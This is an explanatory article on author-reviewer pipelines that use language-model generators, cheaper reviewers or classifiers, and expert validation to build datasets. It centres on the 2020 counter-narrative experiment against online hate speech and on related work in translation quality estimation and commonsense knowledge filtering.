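# Author-reviewer pipelines: filtering machine-generated text before experts validate it

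## What is an author-reviewer pipeline, and where does the idea come from?

An author-reviewer pipeline is a way to get more expert-quality text than experts could write by themselves. A generator, usually a language model, acts as the *author* and writes many candidates. The *reviewer*, a judge that costs less than an expert, discards most of the bad ones. Qualified people then accept, edit or reject each remaining item, a stage known as *expert validation*. Tekiroğlu, Chung and Guerini (2020) proposed this form of the design in *Generating Counter Narratives against Online Hate Speech*. They wanted a large collection of *counter-narratives* (also called counterspeech), which are reasoned, non-aggressive replies to hateful messages.

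One of their examples shows why the middle stage exists. The hateful message claims that Europe is civilised and Muslims should not stay there. The author was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, further trained on expert replies. One of its candidate replies began by calling the message a misunderstanding but ended with the words "Muslims cannot excel at anything". Although on topic, that reply was worse than none. Another candidate asked how anyone could say such a thing about a faith of 1.6 billion people. Two non-experts rated that one suitable, so it passed. An operator from a non-governmental organisation (NGO), trained in answering hate, then decides whether to use it. The operator might approve the reply, add a better argument, or reject it because a rhetorical question will achieve nothing.

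Suppose the author writes 1,000 candidates, and an expert who read them all would accept 300. The reviewer passes 400, including 240 of the 300 that the expert would accept.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | One item from the author, before any review | 1,000 of them |
| Base rate | Share of all candidates that experts would accept if they saw every one | 300 of 1,000, or 30% |
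| Pass rate | Share of candidates that the reviewer lets through | 400 of 1,000, or 40% |
| Precision | Share of passed items that are good | 240 of 400, or 60% |
| Recall | Share of good items that pass | 240 of 300, or 80% |
| Acceptance rate | Share of items shown to experts that they accept, with or without edits | 240 of 400, or 60% |
| Yield | Accepted items per candidate: pass rate times acceptance rate | 40% × 60%, or 24% |

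The reviewer reduces the number of candidates experts read for each one they keep from 3.3 to 1.7, but it also discards 60 good replies before any expert sees them. That loss matters little if the author can write another thousand candidates at almost no cost, unless the reviewer keeps rejecting the same kind of good reply.

Precision and acceptance rate are equal in the table only because "good" there means "acceptable to an expert". In practice, people often measure a reviewer's precision against cheaper labels, such as non-experts' opinions, and then the two figures can differ.

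Many reviewers give a score rather than a yes or no, so someone has to set a *threshold*, the minimum score a candidate needs to pass. The non-experts in the 2020 work scored replies from 0 (not suitable) to 3 (extremely good), and requiring both of them to give at least 2 is stricter than requiring at least 1. A higher threshold usually raises precision and can never raise recall. A trained classifier can do the scoring instead of people, and so can an *LLM judge*, a large language model with a prompt such as "Does this reply answer the message without insulting anyone?"

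*Post-editing* is correcting a machine's draft instead of writing from scratch, for example by replacing a wrong date in an otherwise sound reply. It is usually measured by HTER (human-targeted translation edit rate). *Estimating Machine Translation Post-Editing Effort with HTER* (Specia and Farzindar, 2010) defines HTER as the smallest number of edits that turns the draft into the accepted text, divided by the number of words in the accepted text. Inserting, deleting or replacing a word counts as one edit, and so does moving a run of words. Three edits to a reply that ends up 20 words long give an HTER of 0.15. Tekiroğlu and colleagues take 0.4, a figure from earlier translation research, as the limit of acceptability. That is two edits for every five words, which comes close to rewriting.

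*Repetition rate* measures how often word sequences recur within a dataset. It is calculated over a sliding window of 1,000 words so that datasets of different sizes can be compared. A dataset where every tenth reply is "Do you have a source?" has a high repetition rate. *Novelty* measures how far a dataset differs from the author's training data. An author that copies each of its training examples once produces a dataset with a low repetition rate and a novelty near zero.

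### Writing first and judging afterwards

The names "author" and "reviewer" come from natural language generation, the branch of computing that turns data or logical statements into sentences. Jon Oberlander and Chris Brew used them in *Stochastic Text Generation* (2000). Manurung, Ritchie and Thompson summarize the argument in *An Implementation of a Flexible Author-Reviewer Model of Generation using Genetic Algorithms* (2008). A generation system has two goals: fidelity, which means conveying the right content, and fluency, which means reading naturally. Systems of the time worked from the top down, first settling the content, then planning the text, then choosing the words. But fluency depends on features of the whole text, which arise from many small choices, few of them related to style, so no single step can control it. Oberlander and Brew therefore split the work between an author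 module, which gets the content right, and a reviewer module, which checks the finished text for those overall features.

Manurung and colleagues point out that a system Langkilde and Knight built in 1998 already had an author-reviewer structure. A rule-based generator was the author and a statistical language model was the reviewer. In most present-day pipelines, a language model writes the candidates instead.

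Poetry made a good test because a limerick has to scan as well as mean something. *A Flexible Integrated Architecture For Generating Poetic Texts* (Manurung, Ritchie and Thompson, 2000) describes a program that makes random changes to draft verses, scores the results and repeats the cycle. The 2008 system did the same with a genetic algorithm. It randomly altered a population of 40 texts over 500 rounds, and texts that scored higher for metre and meaning were more likely to have descendants. The researchers asked it to turn two lines of Hilaire Belloc's "The Lion" into a limerick. When the alterations were blind, the best result scored 0.81. It scanned perfectly, but it used its first line twice and left out that the lion is African and has a big head. When the alterations were steered towards the required meaning, the best result scored almost the same, 0.83, but had a different fault, conveying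 nearly all the content in uneven metre.

In a later test on a different limerick, the researchers doubled the weight of meaning in the score and got an opening they liked better: "There is a young lady called Bright. She will travel much faster than light." The trials were tiny, with a lexicon of 134 items, and the researchers who built the system also judged its verse. Still, they illustrate how much the output depends on the reviewer's scoring criteria. The genetic algorithm feeds the reviewer's scores back into the next round of writing, whereas the reviewer in the later, 2020 pipeline only passes or discards each text.

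### Deciding which drafts deserve a human

Machine translation researchers developed a similar filter for a more practical reason. Translators who correct machine output sometimes have to read a bad draft several times before realising they should delete it. According to Specia, Saunders and colleagues (2009), in *Improving the Confidence of Machine Translation Quality Estimates*, this can take longer than translating the sentence from scratch. A program that withholds bad drafts would save that time without improving any translation. Researchers call this task *confidence estimation*, which means predicting the quality of an output without a correct answer to compare it with.

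Blatz, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2004), in *Confidence estimation for machine translation*, made an early and thorough attempt to estimate whether Chinese-to-English output was correct, both for whole sentences and for single words. They proposed several definitions of "correct" because the term is unclear in translation. They took their training labels from automatic quality metrics, counting the top 5% or 30% of sentences as good. Specia and colleagues objected that there is no reason to believe exactly that share of translations is good, and Specia and Farzindar report that the resulting estimates did not help on the tasks tested. Quirk (2004), in *Training a Sentence-Level Machine Translation Confidence Measure*, used human labels instead and found that 350 hand-labelled sentences trained a better filter than a larger set with automatic labels.

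The 2009 work also used human labels. Professional translators graded English-to-Spanish output from three systems on a scale from 1 (translate it again) to 4 (fit for purpose), and a statistical model learned to predict the grade. Its predictions were off by 0.62 to 0.68 of a grade on average. An error of that size is tolerable in a hint to the translator but risky in a filter, because some sentences that need complete retranslation will pass as nearly finished. The researchers therefore chose a confidence level, say 90%, and searched a separate set of graded translations for the predicted score above which 90% of the drafts were good. They used that score as the cutoff instead of the grade they wanted. Precision on new sentences then followed the chosen level, and lowering the level increased recall. The researchers expected different translators to want different settings, since a fast,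 experienced one gains only from very good drafts.

A year later Specia and Farzindar obtained labels from post-editing itself, without extra annotation. Experts had already corrected machine translations of 2,349 sentences from French legal documents, and the distance between each draft and its corrected version gave an HTER score. A model trained on those scores predicted the editing effort for unseen sentences with a correlation of 0.63. Sentence length, a common rule of thumb in the industry, had a correlation of 0.28. On other datasets, the machine's drafts could only be compared with translations people had written independently, and the model's correlation fell to between 0.34 and 0.40. The researchers think such a comparison is a poor measure of editing effort, since two good translations can differ in most of their words.

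By 2010, translation research had a pipeline in which a machine wrote drafts, a trained filter reviewed them, and expert editors corrected those that passed. Every sentence in a legal document needs a translation, so when the filter rejects a draft, a person has to translate that sentence by hand. Someone building a dataset can instead discard the rejected candidate and generate another.

### What changed in 2020, and why

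Tekiroğlu and colleagues cite both lines of work and name two ways they departed from the older author-reviewer architecture. They used it to collect data, whereas earlier systems used it to generate text as an end in itself. They also added a human reviewer, as an alternative to an automatic one, and a final expert who could edit the text as well as approve it.

Researchers developed the author-reviewer pipeline because they had too few good examples of replies to hate speech. Social media platforms mostly respond to hate by deleting posts, suspending accounts or quietly hiding content, all of which invite accusations of censorship. Some NGOs instead train operators to reply, but the operators cannot keep up with the volume. Researchers therefore wanted language models to suggest replies, and training such models requires many hateful messages paired with suitable answers.

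Three groups had already collected such pairs. Mathew and colleagues (2018) crawled social media for real replies to hateful posts and checked by hand which of them countered the hate. Qian and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers write replies from brief instructions. Chung and colleagues (2019) got theirs from trained NGO operators. To compare the datasets, Tekiroğlu and colleagues drew 100 random pairs from each and sorted the replies by type. A reply counts as denouncing if it only tells the other person that the language is unacceptable. The "other" row holds the remaining types, including replies that argue from facts.

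| | Crawled | Crowd workers | Trained operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Very small | About 41,000 replies | About 4,000 pairs |
| Hostile | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only denouncing | 16% | 76% | 10% |
| Denouncing plus another type | 0% | 10% | 9% |
| Other | 34% | 14% | 81% |
| Repetition rate | 3.16 | 4.83 | 2.72 |

Half of the crawled replies were themselves abusive, which disqualifies them as counter-narratives. Crawled data also becomes less usable over time, because researchers usually share it as tweet identifiers for copyright reasons, and the text can't be retrieved once the tweets are gone. The crowd workers followed the rules, but their replies had little substance. Even those in the "other" row were almost all simple statements like "All religions deserve tolerance". Repetition is a practical problem because an operator who posts the same line under every hateful message soon loses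 credibility.

The operators wrote the richest replies but too few of them. They produced 4,000 pairs in three languages, and the researchers reached about 14,000 only by adding paraphrases and translations. Trained people were scarce, and agreements with the organisations that employ them are hard to get. Low output per person does not seem to explain the shortage, since about 100 operators produced some 40 pairs each, while more than 900 crowd workers produced at most about 45 replies each.

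With 100 pairs per dataset, each percentage could be off by up to about ten points, far less than the gaps that matter. A more serious worry is that the three team members who sorted the replies had all helped build the operators' dataset. But the operators also come first and the crowd workers last on repetition rate, which involves no such judgement. The contrast between the crowd and the experts therefore looks fairly solid, though the exact percentages deserve less weight.

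The pipeline was meant to produce as much data as crowdsourcing at close to expert quality. A model trained on the operators' replies would generate text in bulk, non-experts or a classifier would do most of the reading, and the few available operators would only judge and correct. In the first trial, with five operators, this reduced the expert time needed for each usable pair.

### Two things it resembles

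Many current systems generate many outputs and show a user the best few. *More Than Mimicking Reviewers* (2026) describes one that criticizes researchers' manuscripts before they submit them. A generator produces more possible concerns than the report needs. Simple repeated sampling kept producing the same common concerns, so the system rejects any that are too similar to one it already has, gives the generator a list of what to avoid, and continues until it has filled a quota. A selector then picks at most 32 for the report. This is close to the architecture of 2000, and the text goes directly to the person who asked for it. The selector has to find the best of one batch for one reader, whereas the reviewer in a data pipeline has to apply the same standard across batches and may be right to pass nothing. The reviewer's mistakes also last longer, because whatever it passes can end up training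 the next model.

The other close relative is a filter with no expert after it, which becomes tempting as the volume of text grows. *LiRA* (2025), a system of cooperating language-model agents that writes literature reviews, uses a model as the reviewer. If an outline or section falls below the quality thresholds, the reviewer returns structured feedback and triggers a rewrite. After three rounds, the system moves on even if the draft still falls short. Because no person checks the output, nobody learns how much of it experts would accept. A reviewer that lets vague or false statements through will keep doing so, and its own scores won't reveal the problem. When experts check the output, their rejections measure how well the reviewer works, and their edits can serve as labels for training a better one.

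## What did the first experiment do, and what did it find?

Tekiroğlu and colleagues tested their pipeline one stage at a time. They compared four authors, kept the most promising one and tried several reviewers on its output. Then they timed five NGO operators accepting, correcting or rejecting the text that remained.

### Choosing an author

The researchers made four authors by training two copies of each of two models, one on crowd workers' replies to hateful messages and the other on trained operators' replies. The first model was a plain transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, and it learned only from these pairs of messages and replies. The second was GPT-2 medium, which had already learned to write English from 8 million web pages. It had 345 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns) and was the largest version the researchers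 could get at the time.

Qian, Bethke and colleagues (2019) collected the crowd replies for *A Benchmark Dataset for Learning to Intervene in Online Hate Speech*. They showed conversations from the social networks Reddit and Gab to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and asked for a response of at most 140 characters that might curb the hate speech. The workers often named the offensive word and asked the user to stop using it. Tekiroğlu and colleagues used only conversations with a single hateful post, so it was clear which post each reply answered. That left 26,320 pairs for training and 6,337 for testing.

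The expert replies came from *CONAN* (Chung, Kuzmenko and colleagues, 2019), for which NGO trainers wrote typical anti-Muslim messages and operators answered them in sessions of about three hours. Hired annotators later reworded each hateful message twice and translated the French and Italian pairs into English. The training set had 5,366 English pairs: 1,288 original pairs, 1,288 pairs that combined the same replies with reworded messages, and 2,790 translated pairs. The test set used the same 1,288 replies, each paired with the other rewording of its message.

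| Author | Repetition rate | Novelty | BLEU | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer, crowd data | 8.93 | 0.04 | 0.305 | 0.485 |
| GPT-2, crowd data | 5.89 | 0.46 | 0.270 | 0.482 |
| Plain transformer, expert data | 4.89 | 0.10 | 0.569 | 0.457 |
| GPT-2, expert data | 3.23 | 0.70 | 0.316 | 0.445 |

BLEU measures how many short word sequences a generated text shares with texts that people wrote for the same purpose. BERTScore uses another language model to compare their meanings. The plain transformer scored higher than GPT-2 on both, and by a wide margin on BLEU with expert data.

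That is weaker evidence against GPT-2 than it would normally be, because every reply in the expert test set was also in the training set. An author could therefore get a high BLEU score by reproducing replies from its training data. The plain transformer did roughly that, as its novelty of 0.10 shows. Novelty here is based on Jaccard similarity, the number of words two texts share divided by the number of different words in the two together. The transformer answered a message about white women who convert to Islam with "Are you sure? muslim nobel prize winners would suggest otherwise." That looks like a good reply someone wrote to a different message. The crowd data had a similar flaw, because workers often gave the same reply to many posts.

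BLEU would be a poor measure here even without the overlap, because there are many good ways to answer a hateful message and a test set contains only a few of them.

GPT-2 probably copied less because it had already been trained on other English text and mainly had to learn the format and tone. The plain transformer was trained only on the same few thousand pairs, which it went through 100 times.

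GPT-2's replies were also less repetitive and differed more from the training data when it was trained on expert pairs rather than crowd pairs, even though there were almost five times as many crowd pairs. One reply from the crowd-trained version was "Hi there, please refrain from using derogatory comments in the thread." Tekiroğlu and colleagues overstate the expert data's clear advantage when they describe the expert-trained version as more than twice as good on both measures. By their own figures, the crowd-trained version had 1.8 times the repetition rate and the expert-trained version had 1.5 times the novelty.

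However, nonsensical text can also be novel. In reply to a demand to burn the Koran, the winning author quoted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as saying that "Everyone has the right to book his escape from cruelty and oppression", a sentence the Declaration does not contain. The error seems to come from confusing the noun "book" with the verb, as in booking a trip. The researchers report no human suitability ratings for the other three authors, so one of them might have given the reviewers less to discard.

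### Letting the author run on

Markers in each training pair showed where the hateful message and the reply began and ended. To get a reply, the researchers gave the model a hateful message and let it continue the text. At each step, the model drew the next word (or piece of a word) at random from the smallest group of likely candidates whose probabilities added up to 90%. This method, *nucleus sampling*, allows variety but excludes the least likely words.

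After replying to a hateful message, GPT-2 kept generating more pairs of hateful messages and replies, with all the markers in the right places. To collect these pairs as data, the researchers gave the model each hateful message from the expert test set, discarded the direct reply and kept the pairs that followed. This produced about 2,700 new pairs.

An author that generates both the hateful message and the reply needs no new hateful posts, and the resulting dataset doesn't shrink over time as crawled data does. But some of the generated hateful messages were too garbled for anyone to answer.

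### Reviewing the candidates

Some candidates went to the operators without passing through a reviewer. The operators' acceptance rate for these candidates is an estimate of the base rate that any filter has to improve on.

Other candidates went to three non-expert annotators first, and two of them scored each pair from 0 to 3. The researchers gave the annotators a short description of a suitable reply and 20 scored examples, and told them to trust their intuition. A score of 1 meant the reply was suitable after small changes to grammar or meaning, and a 2 meant it was suitable as it stood. The researchers chose this scale over a simple yes or no so that they could try different thresholds on the same scores. They settled on a lenient threshold (at least 1 from both annotators) and a strict one (at least 2 from both).

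| Result of non-expert review | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least 2 from both annotators | 276 | 10.0% |
| At least 1 from both (includes the 276 above) | 902 | 32.6% |
| A 0 from at least one annotator | 1,723 | 62.2% |
| Badly formed hateful message | 145 | 5.2% |

(The last three rows add up to 2,770, so the published total of 2,700 is a round number.)

Most of the author's output was therefore judged unusable by at least one non-expert. Three replies to the message "Girls and boys are brainwashed by the same people" illustrate the thresholds. An unfiltered reply was "That's why most religions end well." The lenient threshold let through "Mindless Hate and fear mongering divide and conquer." The strict one let through "Mindless Hate and fear mongering do not help anyone." Only the last makes sense as an answer, although it would fit under almost any hateful post.

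The machine reviewer was a classifier trained partly on the non-experts' scores, and it passed 40.2% of candidates. In this condition, operators saw pairs from outside the pool of 2,700, presumably because the classifier had already trained on that pool. Any difference in results between the classifier and the other routes may therefore partly reflect the different batches of candidates.

### Timing the operators

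The five operators came from Stop Hate UK, a British charity. Each judged 80 pairs, some from each of four conditions: no reviewer, the lenient threshold, the strict threshold and the classifier. In this *within-subject* design, the same people work under every condition, so an unusually slow or fussy operator affects all of them. The researchers randomized the order of the conditions so that none always came first. No two operators saw the same pair, which spread the sample over more candidates, but there is no way to tell how often two operators would have agreed.

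The operators had instructions to edit a reply only if editing could make it good, and to discard it if it was irrelevant or needed a complete rewrite. The main measure was the average expert time per usable pair.

| Route | Pass rate | Non-expert seconds per passed pair | Expert seconds per usable pair | Acceptance rate | Repetition rate | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators write unaided | – | – | 480 | – | 2.72 | – |
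| No reviewer | 100% | – | 76 | 45% | 3.56 | 0.73 |
| Non-experts, lenient | 33% | 215 | 72 | 54% | 4.31 | 0.70 |
| Classifier | 40% | – | 68 | 63% | 4.48 | 0.68 |
| Non-experts, strict | 10% | 703 | 49 | 72% | 5.70 | 0.65 |

From the second row down, operators accept more pairs and spend less time on each usable one, but the replies become more repetitive and less novel. With the strict threshold, the repetition rate reached 5.70, higher than even the crowd workers' dataset at 4.83. Non-experts also spent 703 seconds on each pair that passed this threshold, which saved an operator only 27 seconds.

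Non-experts and operators also often disagreed about which replies were acceptable. A reply with a 2 from both annotators was supposed to need no editing, yet operators rejected 28% of such pairs. They rejected 46% of the pairs that passed the lenient threshold. Operators accepted 45% of unfiltered output, whereas the non-experts passed only 33% even at the lenient threshold, so the operators weren't simply stricter. The two groups seem to have been looking for partly different things.

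Operators changed little in the replies they edited. HTER was between 0.1 and 0.2 in every condition and fell slightly as the filtering got stricter. The English replies in Chung and colleagues' dataset average about 21 words, and for a reply of that length these scores mean roughly two to four edits. But operators were told to discard any reply that needed rewriting, which made heavy editing unlikely, so the low scores are weak evidence of the quality of the author's output as a whole.

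### Where the time was saved

Giving operators unfiltered drafts, instead of asking them to write, cut the time for a usable pair by 404 seconds, from 480 to 76. Filtering the drafts saved another 27 seconds with the strict threshold, 8 with the classifier and 4 with the lenient threshold. Even with the strict threshold, 94% of the total saving came from generation. Filtering had a larger effect relative to the remaining 76 seconds, of which the strict threshold removed about a third and the classifier about a tenth.

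The filters also don't seem to have reduced the time operators spent on each pair. The phrase "time needed to obtain a proper pair" suggests that the published times include the seconds spent on rejected pairs. If so, operators working without a reviewer spent about 34 seconds on each pair they looked at (45% of 76), compared with 39 seconds for the lenient threshold, 43 for the classifier and 35 for the strict threshold. The filters would then have saved time only because operators had fewer bad pairs to reject for each one they kept.

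The problem with the figure of 480 seconds is that nobody measured it in this experiment. It comes from Chung and colleagues, whose operators, at least 111 people in three countries, took an average of about 8 minutes per reply. Their task was different because they had to think of an argument from scratch, and some of them also wrote the hateful message. Their sessions lasted about three hours, the point at which operators in a pilot had become too tired to be effective, whereas judging 80 ready-made pairs takes less than two hours at the published speeds.

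The largest saving in the table therefore depends on its weakest comparison. Generation still saved more time than the strict threshold did as long as unaided writing takes longer than 103 seconds, and the available measurements are far above that. *Empowering NGOs in Countering Online Hate Messages* (2021) describes a later trial with 112 operators in Britain, France and Italy, in which unaided writing again took about 8 minutes per reply, including any time spent searching the web.

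That trial also suggests that drafts can save less time than the 84% implied by the 2020 figures. Some of the operators used a tool that suggested existing human-written replies to similar messages. Adapting a suggestion took an average of 2.1 minutes in France, 4.3 in Italy and 5.0 in Britain, a saving of between 38% and 73% compared with 8 minutes. Heavier editing probably explains part of the gap. The 2021 operators were told to paraphrase the suggestions so that the same text would not keep appearing online, and their average HTER was above 0.4.

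Some operators in the trial read the suggestions and then wrote their own reply. They took between 3.6 and 5.0 minutes, not much longer than operators who adapted a suggestion. A draft seems to help largely by supplying an argument, and less by saving typing.

The saving also depends on what the expert has to check. The 2020 operators judged whether a reply suited the message, and their published instructions did not ask them to verify any facts. Martone, Bonaldi and Guerini (2026), in *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation*, gave 23 experts drafts from GPT-4o mini, a much later model than GPT-2. The experts left about 40% of the drafts unchanged but still averaged 8 minutes per item, the same time operators had needed to write a reply unaided in 2019. They had to check each draft against source documents and mark the passages that supported it,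 and a better author model does not remove that work.

### How certain are the differences between filters?

Five operators each judged 80 pairs, making 400 judgements in total. Tekiroğlu and colleagues do not say how many judgements fell in each condition, but they mention a list of 20 pairs for each, which is consistent with an even split. An even split would give about 100 judgements per condition, so 45% and 63% would mean about 45 and 63 accepted pairs.

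With samples of that size, chance alone can move the percentages by several points. The standard error of a proportion p in a sample of n is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 5.0 percentage points for the 45% and 4.8 for the 63%. The 95% range extends about two standard errors in each direction, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 55% without a reviewer, and from 54% to 72% with the classifier.

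The difference of 18 points has a standard error of √(0.45 × 0.55/100 + 0.63 × 0.37/100), or about 6.9 points, which gives a range of roughly 4 to 32 points. The classifier's candidates were therefore probably better than unfiltered ones, but the improvement could be anywhere from barely noticeable to very large.

The acceptance rates were 45% with no reviewer, 54% with the lenient threshold, 63% with the classifier and 72% with the strict threshold. For samples of this size, the uncertainty range around a nine-point gain runs from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of more than 20. The test therefore can't establish that any of these options was better than the one listed before it. It does show that the strict threshold was better than no reviewer, with a gap of 27 points and a range of about 14 to 40.

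Even these ranges are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats all 100 judgements in a condition as independent, when each operator supplied 20 of them if they were split evenly. The within-subject design cancels out differences in how strict operators are generally, but not any tendency for the classifier's choices to suit some operators better than others. The published averages don't show whether that happened. A unanimous result from only five people is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because all five would favour the classifier one time in 32 if it made no difference and each operator was equally likely to lean either way.

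The timings are harder to assess, because the researchers didn't report how much they varied. The average was 76 seconds without a reviewer, 72 with the lenient non-expert filter and 68 with the classifier. Tekiroğlu and colleagues conclude that the classifier saved operators more time than the lenient filter did, but a four-second difference, measured on five people and different batches of candidates, is weak evidence for that. The better argument for the classifier is that it did about as well as the lenient filter and, once trained, needed no annotators to score new candidates.

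## How is a filtering classifier chosen, trained and tested?

To build their machine reviewer, Tekiroğlu and colleagues needed labelled examples, a model to train on them, a measure of success and a fresh set of pairs for testing. Building any filter involves much the same steps, and a mistake at any of them can make a good test score weak evidence that the filter works.

*Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (West, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2021) describes a second, much larger case, which aimed to build a collection of everyday causes and effects. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 acted as the author and wrote about 6.5 million statements, each joining an event to an inference, such as "X starts running, so X gets in shape". The reviewer, called a critic, discarded the statements that people would probably reject. Crowd workers with a good record on similar tasks supplied all the judgements,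 and no experts checked the result.

### Collecting the judgements

A filter has to recognise the mistakes made by the model whose text it filters, so it should be trained on labelled examples of that model's output. West and colleagues drew 10,000 statements at random from GPT-3's output and paid for one judgement on each. They trained their filter on 8,000 of these, tuned it on 1,000 and kept the remaining 1,000 for a final test.

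Single judgements are noisy. When three workers rated the same statements, they agreed only moderately (Fleiss' kappa was 0.41, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Random errors in training labels partly cancel out over thousands of examples, so it can make sense to spend the budget on labelling more statements instead of getting more opinions about each. But in a test set, a wrong label can make a correct judgement by the critic count as a mistake, so for their published accuracy figures the researchers asked three workers about each statement and took the majority verdict.

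Tekiroğlu and colleagues had far fewer good examples. Only 276 machine-written pairs had a score of at least 2 from both non-experts, so the researchers added expert-written pairs until they had 1,373 positives. For the 1,373 negatives, they used pairs with at least one score of 0, along with 100 artificial pairs. In 50 of these, the reply was the hateful message repeated word for word, and in the other 50 it was a different hateful message. Without such examples, a classifier might learn to accept any reply that shares the message's topic and vocabulary, as a repeated message does.

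In this mixture, people wrote at least 1,097 of the positives (80%), while GPT-2 wrote nearly all the negatives. A model could therefore do well in training by learning to tell human writing from GPT-2's, which wouldn't help it filter candidates that all come from GPT-2. The classifier may have learned to do this, but that wouldn't raise its test score, because all the replies in the test set were newly generated. The test set consisted of 101 suitable and 101 unsuitable pairs, whose replies non-experts had scored in the same way as before.

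The training data also left out the 626 borderline pairs, nearly a quarter of the pool, that met the lenient threshold but not the strict one. It is unclear from the published description whether the test set left out such pairs too. If it did, the classifier's task was easier in the test than in use.

### Picking a model

The researchers compared BERT and ALBERT, two language models that analyse text instead of generating it. Given a hateful message and a reply, each model predicted whether they made a proper pair. In their earlier, general training, BERT had learned to recognise whether one passage follows another, while ALBERT had learned to tell whether two consecutive passages were in the right order. The second task depends more on coherence, so the researchers expected ALBERT to be better at judging replies.

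ALBERT scored higher than BERT, with precision of 0.74 and recall of 0.73, against 0.69 and 0.65. It classified about 149 of the 202 pairs correctly, compared with about 137 for BERT, a gap small enough that chance could explain it. The researchers also used the same 202 pairs to choose the better model and to report its score. A score reported this way tends to be a little too high, because the top-scoring model has usually benefited from some luck on those pairs.

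West and colleagues avoided that problem by tuning on one set of statements and testing on another. Their critic was RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. It worked best when they first trained it on MNLI, a public collection of sentence pairs labelled for whether one follows from the other. In both projects, the better starting point was a model already trained to judge how two texts relate.

They also tried filtering without labels, by discarding the statements to which GPT-3 assigned the lowest probability. The trained critic did better at every level of precision and recall.

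### Picking a measure

Tekiroğlu and colleagues chose between models by F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). ALBERT scored 0.73 and BERT 0.67. Precision alone can mislead, even though suitable candidates that a filter rejects are easy to replace. The researchers noticed that models with very high precision tended to favour stock replies such as "Evidence please?" Hardly anyone would call that reply unsuitable, so a filter that passes little else will seldom be wrong. But its recall will be poor, and F1 is low when either precision or recall is low.

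F1 is a crude remedy because it gives the two kinds of error equal weight. In practice, wasting a minute of an expert's time and losing a candidate are rarely equally harmful, and the threshold should depend on how harmful each is. F1 also can't show whether the classifier uses the hateful message at all.

A more direct check is to hide part of the input and see how much worse the filter gets. West and colleagues did this with their critic, using *average precision* as the measure. They ranked all the statements by the critic's score, calculated the precision at each good statement down the list, and averaged those figures. A random order scores about the same as the share of good statements, which is why the first row of the table is already so high.

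| What the critic could use | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random order) | 79.3 |
| The inference only | 81.9 |
| The event only | 86.2 |
| Both, but not how they fit together | 87.1 |
| Both, including how they fit together | 94.0 |

GPT-3 made two kinds of mistakes. Some events or inferences were odd by themselves, such as a person who "has a fire in the bath", and a critic can catch those without comparing the event with the inference. Others made sense separately but not together: X cannot find his shirt, and as a result X is wearing a shirt. Comparing the event with the inference accounted for nearly half of the critic's improvement over a random order (6.9 of 14.7 points).

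The same check would suit a filter for counter-narratives. If the filter scored almost as well with the hateful message hidden, it would only be measuring whether replies sound acceptable in general, and it would pass a generic reply such as "Evidence please?" whatever the message said.

### What a stricter cut-off buys

West and colleagues had people judge the statements the critic kept at several cut-offs. The last column below compares the number of good statements in each version, calculated from their figures as size times accuracy, with the number before filtering.

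| Version | Statements | Share kept | Judged acceptable | Share of good statements kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered GPT-3 output | 6.5 million | 100% | 78.5% | 100% |
| Lightest filter | 5.1 million | 78% | 88.4% | 88% |
| | 4.4 million | 68% | 91.5% | 79% |
| | 3.0 million | 46% | 95.3% | 56% |
| Strictest filter | 2.5 million | 38% | 96.4% | 47% |
| Human-written collection | 0.6 million | – | 86.8% | – |

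Dropping the worst-scoring fifth raised accuracy by about ten points and was enough to overtake the human-written collection. After that the gains got expensive. Going from 3.0 to 2.5 million statements added 1.1 points and lost another 9% of the good ones. (By the researchers' measure, variety did not suffer, a result that needs a closer look alongside the more repetitive output of the 2020 filters.)

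The standard was fairly lenient, since a statement counted as acceptable if workers thought it was "sometimes" or "likely" true. The percentages therefore measure how often ordinary people found a statement plausible. That may be the right test for common sense, but it would be a weak one for medical advice or for a reply that an NGO issues in its own name.

### Why a filter's precision depends on the author

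The 2020 classifier had a precision of 0.74 on a test set in which half of the candidates were good. About three quarters of the candidates it passes in use will be good only if half of all the candidates it receives are good.

Given 100 good pairs and 100 bad ones, the classifier's recall of 0.73 means that it passes 73 of the good pairs. Its precision of 0.74 means that those 73 make up 74% of everything it passes, so it passes about 99 pairs, of which about 26 are bad. Its *false-pass rate*, the share of bad pairs it passes, is therefore about 0.26.

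If the kinds of good and bad candidates stay the same, recall and the false-pass rate don't depend on how many there are of each. Precision does. When a share b of all candidates is good,

precision = 0.73b / (0.73b + 0.26(1 − b)).

| Base rate | Pass rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 0.24 |
| 30% | 40% | 0.55 |
| 45% | 47% | 0.70 |
| 50% (the test set) | 49% | 0.74 |
| 80% | 64% | 0.92 |

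With a poor author, three quarters of the candidates this classifier passes are bad. With a very good author, 80% of candidates are good before filtering and 92% after, but the classifier discards 27% of the good ones.

The 2020 trial provides a rough check of the formula. Operators accepted 45% of unfiltered pairs, so the formula predicts that they would accept about 70% of the pairs the classifier passed. They accepted 63%. With around 100 judgements, the difference could be due to chance. Non-experts supplied the test labels, so it could also be due to operators and non-experts having different standards.

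The operators' decisions can also be used to estimate how well the classifier did. It passed 40.2% of candidates and operators accepted 63% of those, so about 25% of all candidates both passed and were accepted. If operators would have accepted 45% of all candidates, the classifier found only 56% of the pairs they wanted, well below the 73% in the test. It let through 27% of the pairs they didn't want, almost exactly as the test predicted. These figures are only approximate because they come from different batches and small samples, but they suggest that the classifier's main fault was discarding pairs that operators would have accepted. This is hard to notice in practice because nobody sees the discarded pairs.

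The cheapest protection is to have experts label a random sample of *unfiltered* candidates. These labels give the base rate and the filter's recall and false-pass rate as measured against expert judgment, whereas labels on passed items alone give only its precision.

### Testing again when the author changes

Replacing the author changes both the base rate and the kinds of mistakes in the text. The formula can correct for the new base rate, but no formula can correct for kinds of mistakes that were not in the filter's training data.

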